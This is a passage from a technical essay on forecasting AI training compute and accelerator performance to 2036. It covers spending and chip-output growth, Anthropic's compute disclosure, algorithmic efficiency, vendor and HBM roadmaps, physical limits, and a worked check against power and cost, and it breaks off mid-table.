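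*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that computing speed per dollar has improved about 1.5x a year and that investment in hardware has grown about 2.5x a year over the past decade. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.75x a year. If training compute for the largest runs grew 4.5x a year, the middle of Epoch AI's range, longer runs and better utilisation would account for the remaining factor of 1.2.

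| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Share of the total (on a log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2.5x | 98x | 61% |
| Price-performance | 1.5x | 7.6x | 27% |
| Training time and utilisation | 1.2x | 2.5x | 12% |
| All three | 4.5x | 1,800x | 100% |

Training time is likely to stop growing first. Suppose a developer must finish by a certain date and is stuck with the chips and methods available on the day the run starts. Starting L years before the deadline gives L years of computing, but with older technology. If technology improves by a factor of e^g a year, the value of the run is proportional to:

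L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. If chips improve 1.5x a year and algorithms 3x, g is ln(1.5 × 3), or about 1.5, and the best run length is eight months. If algorithms improve 6x a year, it is five and a half months. A developer whose runs now take three months can therefore gain at most a factor of two or three from longer runs. Developers can loosen this limit by training an existing model further with newer methods, which Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both do.

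Spending matters more because it has contributed most of the growth. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about 3x a year. Three more years of 4x growth would take Anthropic from about $40 billion a year to $2.6 trillion, so I don't expect planners to find that rate credible for long.

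### Chip output and the share used in one run

The second breakdown starts from the factories. For a run of fixed length:

Training compute ∝ chip output × performance per unit of chip area × share of the world's capacity used in the run

Epoch AI's sales estimates show how the first two factors have grown. NVIDIA sold about 220,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2022, mostly A100s, and about 1.07 million in the same quarter of 2024, mostly H100s. It sold 4.8 times as many chips, with 2.3 times the computing power per chip on average, so total computing power rose 11-fold, or 3.4x a year. About two thirds of the growth (again on a log scale) came from selling more chips. The A100 and H100 are almost the same size, so here performance per chip is a fair substitute for performance per area. It is not a fair substitute for later NVIDIA chips, which join two pieces of silicon of about that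 size.

Total computing capacity across all manufacturers has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, new sales have grown more slowly, at the 2.5x a year given in the first section, down from a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at 2.5x a year, growth in total capacity will also fall towards 2.5x, because recent sales make up most of the total.

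If the largest run grows 4.5x a year while the world's capacity grows 3.3x, the run's share of that capacity rises 1.36x a year. If capacity grows only 2.5x, the share rises 1.8x a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they started from 25% and each company devotes a constant fraction of its compute to its largest run, at these rates the three would need every AI chip in the world between late 2027 and early 2030.

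The share is therefore the factor to watch. Once it stops rising, as Epoch AI points out, growth at the leading companies depends on total chip production, which is currently growing about 2.5x a year. A company could still put more of its own compute into one run, but Anthropic's recent figures suggest that it has not been doing this.

### Estimating undisclosed runs

When a company publishes neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from the number of chips, the length of the run and utilisation. The errors in these inputs multiply. For example, if the chip count and the length of the run could each be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and utilisation could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the highest estimate is more than eight times the lowest.

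In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that most compute figures for the largest recent training runs are informal estimates, and warn that other estimated trends, such as the rate of efficiency gains, may have influenced them. If so, the recent data partly reflect the trend they are supposed to test.

### Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December 2026

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gave outsiders a rare chance to check such estimates. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper that used the 6-operations rule. He was answering Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's pretraining losses in November and proposed using them to set shared limits on AI development. (Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower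 is better.)

Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, adds that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said many used far less. The 10^26 FLOP figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

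Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, even with no limits on its own research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

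The disclosure is hard to reconcile with the old trend. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at 4x to 5x a year puts the largest training run by June 2026 at 1.8–3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, which is at least 18 times the level that most Claude models stayed under.

But "most" allows exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the news as a serious problem for treaties that would rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He thought the smaller runs were probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0.

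His own estimate for the Opus 4 models shows how outsiders can end up too high. He had worked backwards from the price of the models to their active parameters, and from there to compute:

| | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disclosure | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| After the disclosure | 450 billion | 60 | 0.7 × 10^26 |

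Cutting the parameter count by less than a third and halving the number of training tokens per parameter can reduce compute more than fourfold, because compute is proportional to the square of the parameter count. Both sets of assumptions fit Anthropic's prices if each is paired with a different guess about how efficiently Anthropic runs its chips.

Nesov also lowered his estimate for a large 2027 run from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. His formula now gives a model of 12–16 trillion total parameters at 8x sparsity, down from his earlier projection of 30 trillion. The smaller run would still occupy the same chips for about as long, because he now assumes 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, and 16-bit runs 4.4 times slower on NVIDIA's Rubin chips. A FLOP count is therefore a poor guide to how many chips a run needs unless the number format is also given.

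In the same reply, Nesov considers the case where Fable 5.0, released in June 2026, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That would be 15 times GPT-4's compute after three and a quarter years, or growth of 2.3x a year. A run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in mid-2027 would raise the average since GPT-4 to 2.8x a year. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay that run, the pretraining of its next frontier model, by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

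Epoch AI's measurement of growth up to 2024 still holds, because most of that growth came before these models and the disclosure covers only one company. OpenAI, Google or xAI may have trained something much larger. But the disclosure does weaken the assumption that a more capable model must have taken a larger training run.

It also isn't a reason to expect lower demand for chips. By the calculation above, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about $800 million worth of H100s for three months. If the chips last four years, three months of use accounts for $50 million of their cost, or about 0.5% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Power, networks and buildings would add to that cost, but the great majority of the spending must be going to other things, such as serving customers and running experiments.

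### How algorithmic efficiency replaces larger runs

Forecasters often combine the two sources of progress in one number:

Effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If efficiency improves 3x a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after. A developer that keeps its runs at 10^26 still triples its effective compute every year.

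Earlier studies of image and language models estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. Genewein and colleagues cite its estimate as about 6x a year. From GPT-4's release to June 2026, 3x a year compounds to 35-fold and 6x to about 340-fold. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would then be equivalent to one of 3.5 × 10^27 to 3.4 × 10^28 FLOP with the methods of early 2023. The low end of that range is about what the old trend in physical compute predicted, and the high end is well above it.

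These estimates depend on how much compute each model used. If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind recent models, they have probably underestimated how fast efficiency is improving.

Some capability gains come from improvements made after pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives their scores on Anthropic's capability index as 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 to o3's 149. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an informal Anthropic estimate that such post-training improvements are worth another 3x a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in capabilities progress to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement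 learning took off.

Experiments on small models give a much lower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They measured how much compute each combination needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9x a year.

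Scale explains part of the difference, because many improvements help large runs more than small ones. Patel and Han think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible. In an invented example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a mixture-of-experts design saves only 10% of the effort at 10^20 FLOP but makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

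If some efficiency gains appear only as runs get larger, a forecaster who assumes that runs stop growing can't also assume that efficiency keeps improving at its old rate. Progress in algorithms also needs research compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so ten times the research compute with the same labour gives 2.8 times the progress. The exponents are assumptions, but in any model of this kind a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as training runs.

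### Projections to 2036

The table below projects training compute for ten years, starting from the 3 × 10^26 FLOP that Nesov considered for Fable 5.0. That starting point could easily be wrong by a factor of 4. The slow and linear rows use the curves from the first section, with compute growing 2.5x in the first year.

| Growth from 2026 | Increase by 2036 | Largest run in 2036 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
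| Slow | 5.7x | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| Linear | 16x | 5 × 10^27 |
| 1.5x a year (price-performance alone) | 58x | 2 × 10^28 |
| 2.5x a year | about 10,000x | 3 × 10^30 |
| 3.75x a year | 550,000x | 2 × 10^32 |
| 4.5x a year | 3.4 million x | 1 × 10^33 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training compute has recently grown 4.5x a year, but guess that growth will average 2.5x a year over the decade. If run length stays fixed and price-performance improves 1.5x a year, 2.5x growth requires spending on chips for the largest run to rise 1.7x a year, from $1 billion to about $165 billion over the decade. Growth of 4.5x requires that spending to triple every year, reaching $59 trillion, roughly half of the world's annual economic output.

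Nesov's earlier projection, extended beyond 2031 at 1.7x a year as in the previous section, reaches 3 × 10^30 FLOP in 2036, the same as the 2.5x row. The agreement is partly luck, because he started from a run four times as large and expected growth to start fast and then slow. Still, 2.5x a year is a more defensible central rate for a decade than 4.5x, and chip sales have been growing at the same rate.

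Genewein and colleagues project effective compute instead. They multiply annual growth factors of 1.5x for hardware, 2.5x for investment and 3x for algorithms, and round the result down to 10x a year. If the trends hold, effective compute grows by a factor of 10 billion over a decade. They stress that the uncertainty in each factor compounds. Their figure is of little use for sizing a building because a factor of tens of thousands comes from better algorithms, which require no additional chips.

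In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s frontier models could use about 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute and about a million times its effective compute. If those levels were reached at the start of 2030, steady exponential growth would put training compute at 27 times GPT-4's by June 2026, or 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A Fable 5.0 trained on 3 × 10^26 FLOP would be somewhat behind that path. Steady growth would also put effective compute at about 740 times GPT-4's by that date. The Fable 5.0 run would use 15 times GPT-4's training compute, which, combined with efficiency gains of 3x to 6x a year, gives 530 to 5,000 times GPT-4's effective compute.

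## How to project accelerator performance

The model sizes Nesov projects above depend on the memory of a rack, and the training compute projection depends on FLOP/s per dollar. Each of these hardware quantities needs its own projection.

### Growth rates by quantity

According to Epoch AI, the 16-bit speed of AI chips has grown 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, a study from the time of the H100, found that memory bandwidth grew more slowly, doubling about every four years, with a 90% interval of three to five years. Memory capacity grew at about the same pace as bandwidth. The study gave no growth rate for the links between chips.

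Energy efficiency has improved faster. Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that FLOP/s per watt doubled every two years. Epoch AI reports that price-performance improves by 30% a year, well below the 50% that Genewein and colleagues use. Over ten years, 30% compounds to a factor of 14 and 50% to a factor of 58.

The table compares these trends with the change in specifications between two NVIDIA flagships, the P100 of 2016 and the Rubin GPU of 2026.

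| Quantity | Published trend, per year | P100 | Rubin | P100 to Rubin, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 36% | 1.9 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^15 | 71% |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 19% | 0.73 | 22 | 41% |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | about 19% | 16 | 288 | 34% |
| Link speed (terabytes per second) | none | 0.16 | 3.6 | 37% |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per watt | 40% | 6 × 10^10 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 43% |
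| FLOP/s per dollar | 30% | – | – | – |

The flagships improved much faster than the published trends for speed and memory. One reason is that Epoch AI's data also include gaming cards and small, cheap chips. Another is that a Rubin GPU draws about 1,800 watts, six times as much as a P100. Rahman's trend covers only leading chips and accounts for their power use, and it almost matches the flagship rate. Someone sizing a rack for the newest machines should start from the flagship rate, but a trend for all chips may better predict the performance of a mixed fleet.

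A trend fitted to announcement dates predicts the performance of newly announced chips, which data centres get some months later. For example, Epoch AI's data gives March 2024 as the release date of NVIDIA's B200. NVIDIA announced the chip that month, but most customers had to wait until 2025 to get it.

### From a total gain to a yearly rate

Published gains often cover several years at once. To convert one to a yearly rate, take the root for the number of years:

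Growth per year = (total gain)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

Stojkovic and colleagues found that compute speed increased 12-fold and memory bandwidth 5-fold over the nine years to 2025. That is compound growth of 32% a year for compute (12^(1/9) − 1) and 20% for bandwidth (5^(1/9) − 1). Dividing the compute gain, 11 times the starting speed, by nine gives 122% a year, but this is a linear rate measured against the 2016 chip and can't be used for compounding.

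The ratio of compute to bandwidth therefore grew 1.32 ÷ 1.20 = 1.10x a year, or 2.4x over the period. At those rates, it would grow another 2.6x in the next ten years.

### Why memory limits text generation

Serving many users together keeps a chip's arithmetic units busier, as the first section explained. The number of users needed follows from the chip's specifications. With B conversations at once, reading the parameters and doing the arithmetic take equally long when:

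B = bytes per parameter × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

With fewer conversations than this, the arithmetic units wait for memory. A P100 running a 16-bit model reached the balance at about 26 conversations, while a Rubin GPU running a 4-bit model needs about 570. This calculation is a simple form of the roofline model, which Stojkovic and colleagues use to estimate performance. In that model, a chip's speed on a task is limited by its arithmetic or its memory, whichever is slower.

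Mixture-of-experts models make the balance harder to reach. Kimi K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, so an average expert receives one token in 56. Keeping the arithmetic units busy would take about 32,000 simultaneous conversations, each with its own key-value cache. Even at 1 gigabyte each, the caches would need 32 terabytes of memory, and a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 21. More FLOP/s would therefore speed up text generation very little on a model like this.

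When a model reads a prompt, the chip can process thousands of tokens together, so more FLOP/s shortens the wait for the first token. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that AI agents vary widely in how much arithmetic they need per unit of memory bandwidth and per unit of memory capacity, depending on the task, the model's design and how operators serve it. The paper argues for systems that combine different kinds of hardware. No single growth rate would describe a whole fleet of such systems.

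### One-off gains and repeatable gains

A forecaster who extends a hardware trend assumes that whatever caused it can happen again. NVIDIA's V100, released in 2017, was the first of its GPUs with tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. They did 16-bit arithmetic about four times as fast as the rest of the chip. Introducing them gave a speedup that NVIDIA can't repeat, although it can improve them.

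The V100's tensor cores run at 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Blackwell Ultra, released in August 2025, reaches 1.5 × 10^16 in 4-bit arithmetic, which is 125 times as fast, or about 80% growth a year. That gain breaks down as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers | 6x | One more halving, perhaps two |
| Joining two pieces of silicon in one package | 2x | Several more steps, with more power each time |
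| Speed of each piece of silicon in 16-bit arithmetic | 10x | Can continue, probably more slowly |

Only the growth rate in the last row, 33% a year, looks likely to last. Over ten years, 33% a year gives a factor of 17, compared with about 360 at 80%. About half of the gain in that row came from fitting more transistors on each piece of silicon (about 104 billion, up from 21 billion). The rest came from higher clock speeds and from using more of the chip for matrix arithmetic, which is limited by the chip's area.

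**Number formats.** Accelerators compute faster with shorter numbers because the size of a multiplier circuit scales roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. But a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, a 2-bit number would have only four, and designers already have to add a shared scaling factor for each small group of 4-bit numbers to keep models accurate. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit parameters has also given a one-off memory gain, since the same HBM holds four times as many parameters and delivers them four times as fast.

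Rubin is 3.3 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra in 4-bit inference but only 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, which is about the same as the increase in transistors. From the H100 to Rubin, FLOP/s per watt grew about 12% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and about 36% a year in 8-bit. NVIDIA has been giving more of each chip to number formats with fewer bits, so the 16-bit figure understates progress for anyone who can use 8 bits. The 8-bit growth comes partly from this shift, which will eventually end.

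Larger racks link more GPUs closely, which lets operators spread a model's experts and caches over more memory. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that a Blackwell Ultra GPU has about 1.9 times as much inference capacity in a group of 72 as in a group of eight, with the same silicon. Moving from 72 to 144 may help again, but the gain is smaller for a model that already fits comfortably in one group.

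**Changing suppliers.** Buyers can get a one-off gain in price-performance by switching to another company's chips. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra, Quilici et al., 2026) reports that Google's seventh-generation TPU gave up to 50% more performance per dollar than NVIDIA's B200 and B300 in an 8-bit test on one model. In another test, Amazon's Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, although the NVIDIA system produced its first token sooner (*AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark*, EconoTimes, 2026). If price-performance improves by 30% a year, a 2.28x gain equals about three years of improvement.

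### Why inference capacity grew faster than FLOP/s

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) introduces an index that compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. On the index's agent workloads, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, though its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high.

Memory capacity helps explain how the difference gets so large. If a model's parameters fill 500 gigabytes, eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, which leaves 140 for caches. Eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs have 2,304 gigabytes in total, which leaves 1,804. The Blackwell Ultra GPUs have 3.6 times the memory but room for the caches of nearly 13 times as many conversations.

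Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales. It is the source of the first section's growth figures, 4.6x for agent capacity and 2.6x for raw compute. Agent capacity per unit of compute therefore rose about 1.8x in a year.

A forecast based on peak FLOP/s leaves out that factor, but applying it to every future year would overestimate growth, because part of it comes from replacing one kind of machine with another. Suppose a fleet has only H100s and GB300s. By the index, a GB300 provides ten times as much agent capacity per unit of compute as an H100. If GB300s went from 30% to 62% of the fleet's compute in a year, agent capacity per unit of compute would rise 1.8x. Replacing all the remaining H100s would add only another 1.5x, and the gains would then stop until a new generation changed the ratio. Compounding 1.8x for five years would instead give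 a factor of about 19.

It's safer to project raw compute first, then add a separate allowance for each new generation of machines, based on its memory, links and rack size. A fleet's average performance per chip also changes when buyers change their mix of chips. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs through the chip company Broadcom rose about 65% in one quarter of 2026, while the computing power shipped doubled. By those figures, the change in mix alone made the average chip shipped about 20% more powerful than three months earlier.

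Peak FLOP/s is still a reasonable basis for projecting training performance. Training processes many tokens together, as prompt reading does, so arithmetic more often limits its speed.

The inference index depends on the workload that Epoch AI chose. For example, in Epoch AI's tests, the wait for the first token grew with the square of the context length for GPT-5.6 but almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. A fleet serving one kind of model could gain more from extra FLOP/s than a fleet serving the other.

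### Reading vendors' performance claims

Even one machine has no single inference speed. Nexithon Technologies gives results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, from the benchmark MLPerf Endpoints:

| Requests at once | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each user | Wait for first token (90% of requests are faster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
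| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

The total is 61 times higher in the second row, but each user gets a fifth of the speed. NVIDIA (2026) presents the rack as the leader on this benchmark for agents. The benchmark is useful for comparing machines, but calculating a growth rate from it requires choosing a row.

Ratios between generations are even more sensitive to this choice. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports NVIDIA's own measurement that Vera Rubin NVL72 produces up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 NVL72 when running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second for each user. None of the gains in the chip's specifications comes close to 30x. The older machine can probably serve very few users at once at that speed, which makes the ratio larger than it would be at a slower speed.

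The measured gain from a new accelerator depends heavily on the model it runs. In NVIDIA's comparison with the older H200, GB300 produced up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times as many with Kimi K3. Eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, which is enough for DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters at 4 bits each. Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes, so the older servers have to work together over a slower network. That probably explains much of the difference, so a forecaster who treated 80x as a hardware trend would be projecting an effect of Kimi K3's size.

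Some gains don't need new chips. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius added a shared flash memory store for old caches to an eight-GPU server. Over eight hours of recorded coding sessions, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour as with HBM alone. Without the store, 60% of the server's prompt reading repeated work from earlier in the same session. An operator can make this improvement once on an existing fleet, so a forecaster shouldn't count it again as progress in the next chip.

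A planner can compare accelerator generations by fixing the model, the context length and the longest acceptable wait, then counting the requests per second that each generation completes within that wait. Engineers call this rate goodput. It is lower than the advertised peak, but a planner can use it to work out how many users the machine can serve.

### Vendor roadmaps to about 2030

NVIDIA announces its plans furthest ahead. In March 2025 it named its next architectures, up to Feynman in 2028. The table combines that plan with later specifications and industry estimates of power. A "package" here is what NVIDIA now counts as one GPU, and it holds two or more pieces of silicon.

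| System | Planned for | Packages per rack | 4-bit inference speed per package (FLOP/s) | Power per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | second half of 2025 | 72 | 15 × 10^15 | about 140 kilowatts |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | second half of 2026 | 72 | 50 × 10^15 | 190–230 kilowatts |
| Rubin Ultra, in a Kyber rack | second half of 2027 | 144 | 100 × 10^15 | 600 kilowatts |
| Feynman | 2028 | – | – | – |

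The 2025 plan lists four pieces of silicon per package for Rubin Ultra and two for Rubin, so the doubling in speed comes entirely from more silicon. It lists a new kind of HBM for Feynman but no speed. Projections beyond 2027 therefore have little vendor data behind them, even though the roadmap appears to reach 2028.

Power per rack would more than quadruple between the first and third rows. The number of packages per rack would double, and the rest of the increase would come from each package using more power. NVIDIA is designing an 800-volt supply for racks of a megawatt or more.

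Announced dates are best treated as the earliest likely dates. NVIDIA announced Blackwell in March 2024 but then had to correct a manufacturing flaw, and it did not ship complete racks in large numbers until 2025. Rubin has kept closer to its schedule. Measured results were available by August 2026, and NVIDIA says the chip is in full production. For Rubin Ultra, the reported delays to the Kyber rack matter more than the chip's speed, because without Kyber, operators could not link as many GPUs together.

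Sales data show a possible slowdown since 2024 in the growth of new computing capacity, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Chip performance improves in steps, so a trend measured just before or after a step will be misleading.

Google and Amazon publish less about future chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, came out in 2025, and in April 2026 the company announced an eighth generation in two versions, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. The training chip has faster arithmetic, and the inference chip has more memory and bandwidth. The growth rates of the two versions may diverge further in later generations.

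Amazon launched Trainium3 in December 2025 and announced Trainium4 without a firm release date. It promised that Trainium4 would have at least three times Trainium3's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, six times its speed in 4-bit, and four times its memory bandwidth. Trainium3 runs 4-bit arithmetic no faster than 8-bit, so a factor of two in the sixfold gain comes from the format. Amazon also plans for bandwidth to grow faster than 8-bit compute in this generation, contrary to the long-run trend.

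Memory makers have their own roadmap. HBM comes as stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The current standard, HBM4, doubled the number of data connections per stack. A laboratory at KAIST, a South Korean university, published a long-range forecast in 2025:

| Generation | Expected year | Bandwidth per stack (terabytes per second) | Largest capacity per stack (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
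| HBM4 | 2026 | 2 | 48 |
| HBM5 | 2029 | 4 | 80 |
| HBM6 | 2032 | 8 | 120 |
| HBM7 | 2035 | 24 | 192 |

Bandwidth per stack would grow 26% a year to 2032 and 32% a year to 2035, faster than the historical 19–20% for memory bandwidth per chip. Capacity would grow only about 17% a year. These are academic targets, and no manufacturer has committed to the later ones. Power per stack would also roughly double between 2026 and 2035. Rubin's eight stacks each supply 2.75 terabytes per second, which is already more than the bandwidth in the HBM4 row.

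### Physical limits in the 2030s

The next few process generations offer modest gains. TSMC, which manufactures most of these chips, expects its A14 process in 2028 to use 25–30% less power than its 2025 N2 process at the same speed, with about 20% more transistors per unit of area. That power reduction means 1.33 to 1.43 times as much work per joule, or 10–13% more a year. This is far below the historical 40% a year, so chip design, number formats and packaging would have to supply the rest to maintain that rate.

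Growth in on-chip memory density has slowed even more. A bit takes up the same area in TSMC's main 3-nanometre process as in its 5-nanometre process. The 2-nanometre process improves on that, but designers can't count on each generation for much more fast memory beside the arithmetic units.

Studies of the limits reach different dates, partly because they measure different things. In *Predicting GPU Performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) modelled how small transistors can get and how many cores a GPU can hold. They expected GPUs of the current kind to stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. AMD's MI300X passed the lower figure in 2023, with 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so at most a factor of about six remains before the upper one. But the limit applies to a single GPU, and manufacturers can change what counts as a single GPU by joining more silicon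 in a package.

Energy sets a looser limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added up the energy a chip must use to switch transistors and charge wires, plus the energy it loses through leakage. (CMOS is the kind of transistor circuit in nearly all current chips.) Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Rubin does about 2 × 10^13 at its training speed, so efficiency could improve about 240-fold. If it improves 40% a year, chips would reach the limit in the early 2040s. The estimate is uncertain, but a tenfold error would move the date by only seven years.

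The industry's roadmaps differ on what will happen before then. Editions of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems from the early 2020s projected that transistor layouts would stop shrinking around 2028, with later gains coming from stacked circuits. A 2022 roadmap from the Belgian research centre imec shows a new process generation every two years until 2036. The two differ less than these dates suggest, because imec's roadmap also relies on stacking one transistor on top of another in the 2030s, and because the sizes in the names of process generations keep falling even when the features on the chip hardly shrink.

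The harder disagreement is over how much stacking will help. Stacking can fit more transistors in a given area, but they all produce heat, and the lower layers are harder to cool. If energy per operation falls only 10% a year, a chip with twice as many transistors can't run them all at full speed without more power. Both roadmaps support continued growth in transistor density through stacking, but neither gives good reason to expect efficiency to improve 40% a year.

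### Projections to 2036

The table extends each published trend for ten years, well beyond the vendors' plans, using the slow, linear and exponential curves from the first section.

| Quantity | First-year gain | Slow | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s per accelerator | 36% | 2.1x | 4.6x | 22x |
| Memory bandwidth per accelerator | 20% | 1.6x | 3x | 6.2x |
| FLOP/s per watt | 40% | 2.3x | 5x | 29x |
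| FLOP/s per dollar | 30% | 1.9x | 4x | 14x |

The linear column is the most defensible central case for performance per watt. Ten years of process improvements at 12% a year would give 3.1x, and halving the number of bits per value once more could roughly double that for work that tolerates the lower precision. The exponential column would need large gains from chip design every year, even though designers have already used tensor cores and 4-bit numbers.

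Speed per accelerator could grow faster than efficiency, since manufacturers can add silicon and operators can supply more power. An accelerator that is five times as efficient and draws three times the power is 15 times as fast. In a building with a fixed power supply, though, switching to these accelerators would raise total speed only fivefold.

Memory bandwidth could grow faster than its historical trend. If the KAIST forecast holds, bandwidth per stack alone would rise about 16-fold in ten years, more than twice the exponential figure in the table. Compute would then no longer grow faster than memory bandwidth, and might grow more slowly. A planner who extends the old 10% annual gap to 2036 should therefore also test a case in which the gap closes.

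## How to check a projection against power, chips, data and money

A growth rate fitted to past data can imply a training run that needs more electricity, memory or money than anyone could supply. To test for this, a forecaster converts each year's projected compute into chips, power, training tokens and dollars, then compares each figure with what could be available by that date.

### One year worked through

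On the fast path in the training-compute projections, compute for the largest run grows 4.5x a year, from 3 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2026 to about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in mid-2028.

1. Start with chips. An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so in three months at 40% utilisation it does 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The run needs about 960,000 H100s, or the equivalent in newer chips.
2. Convert chips to power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's data centres at 1.9 gigawatts and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. If efficiency improves 40% a year, that falls to 0.48 kilowatts by mid-2028, and the run needs about 460 megawatts.
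3. Work out the tokens. At 120 tokens per active parameter, the ratio Nesov uses for 8x sparsity, this much compute trains a model with 2.9 trillion active parameters on 350 trillion tokens.
4. Add up the cost. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes debt of $34.5 billion for just over 1 gigawatt of Google's TPUs, and $15.2 billion for buildings that can power 1.43 gigawatts of equipment. Together these come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to the $50 billion upper estimate from Jensen Huang that The Information reports. The run's machines and buildings would cost about $21 billion.

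The same steps give a figure for every year on this path:

| Mid-year | Largest run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents | Power | Machines and buildings | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 × 10^26 | 47,000 | 45 megawatts | $2 billion | 77 |
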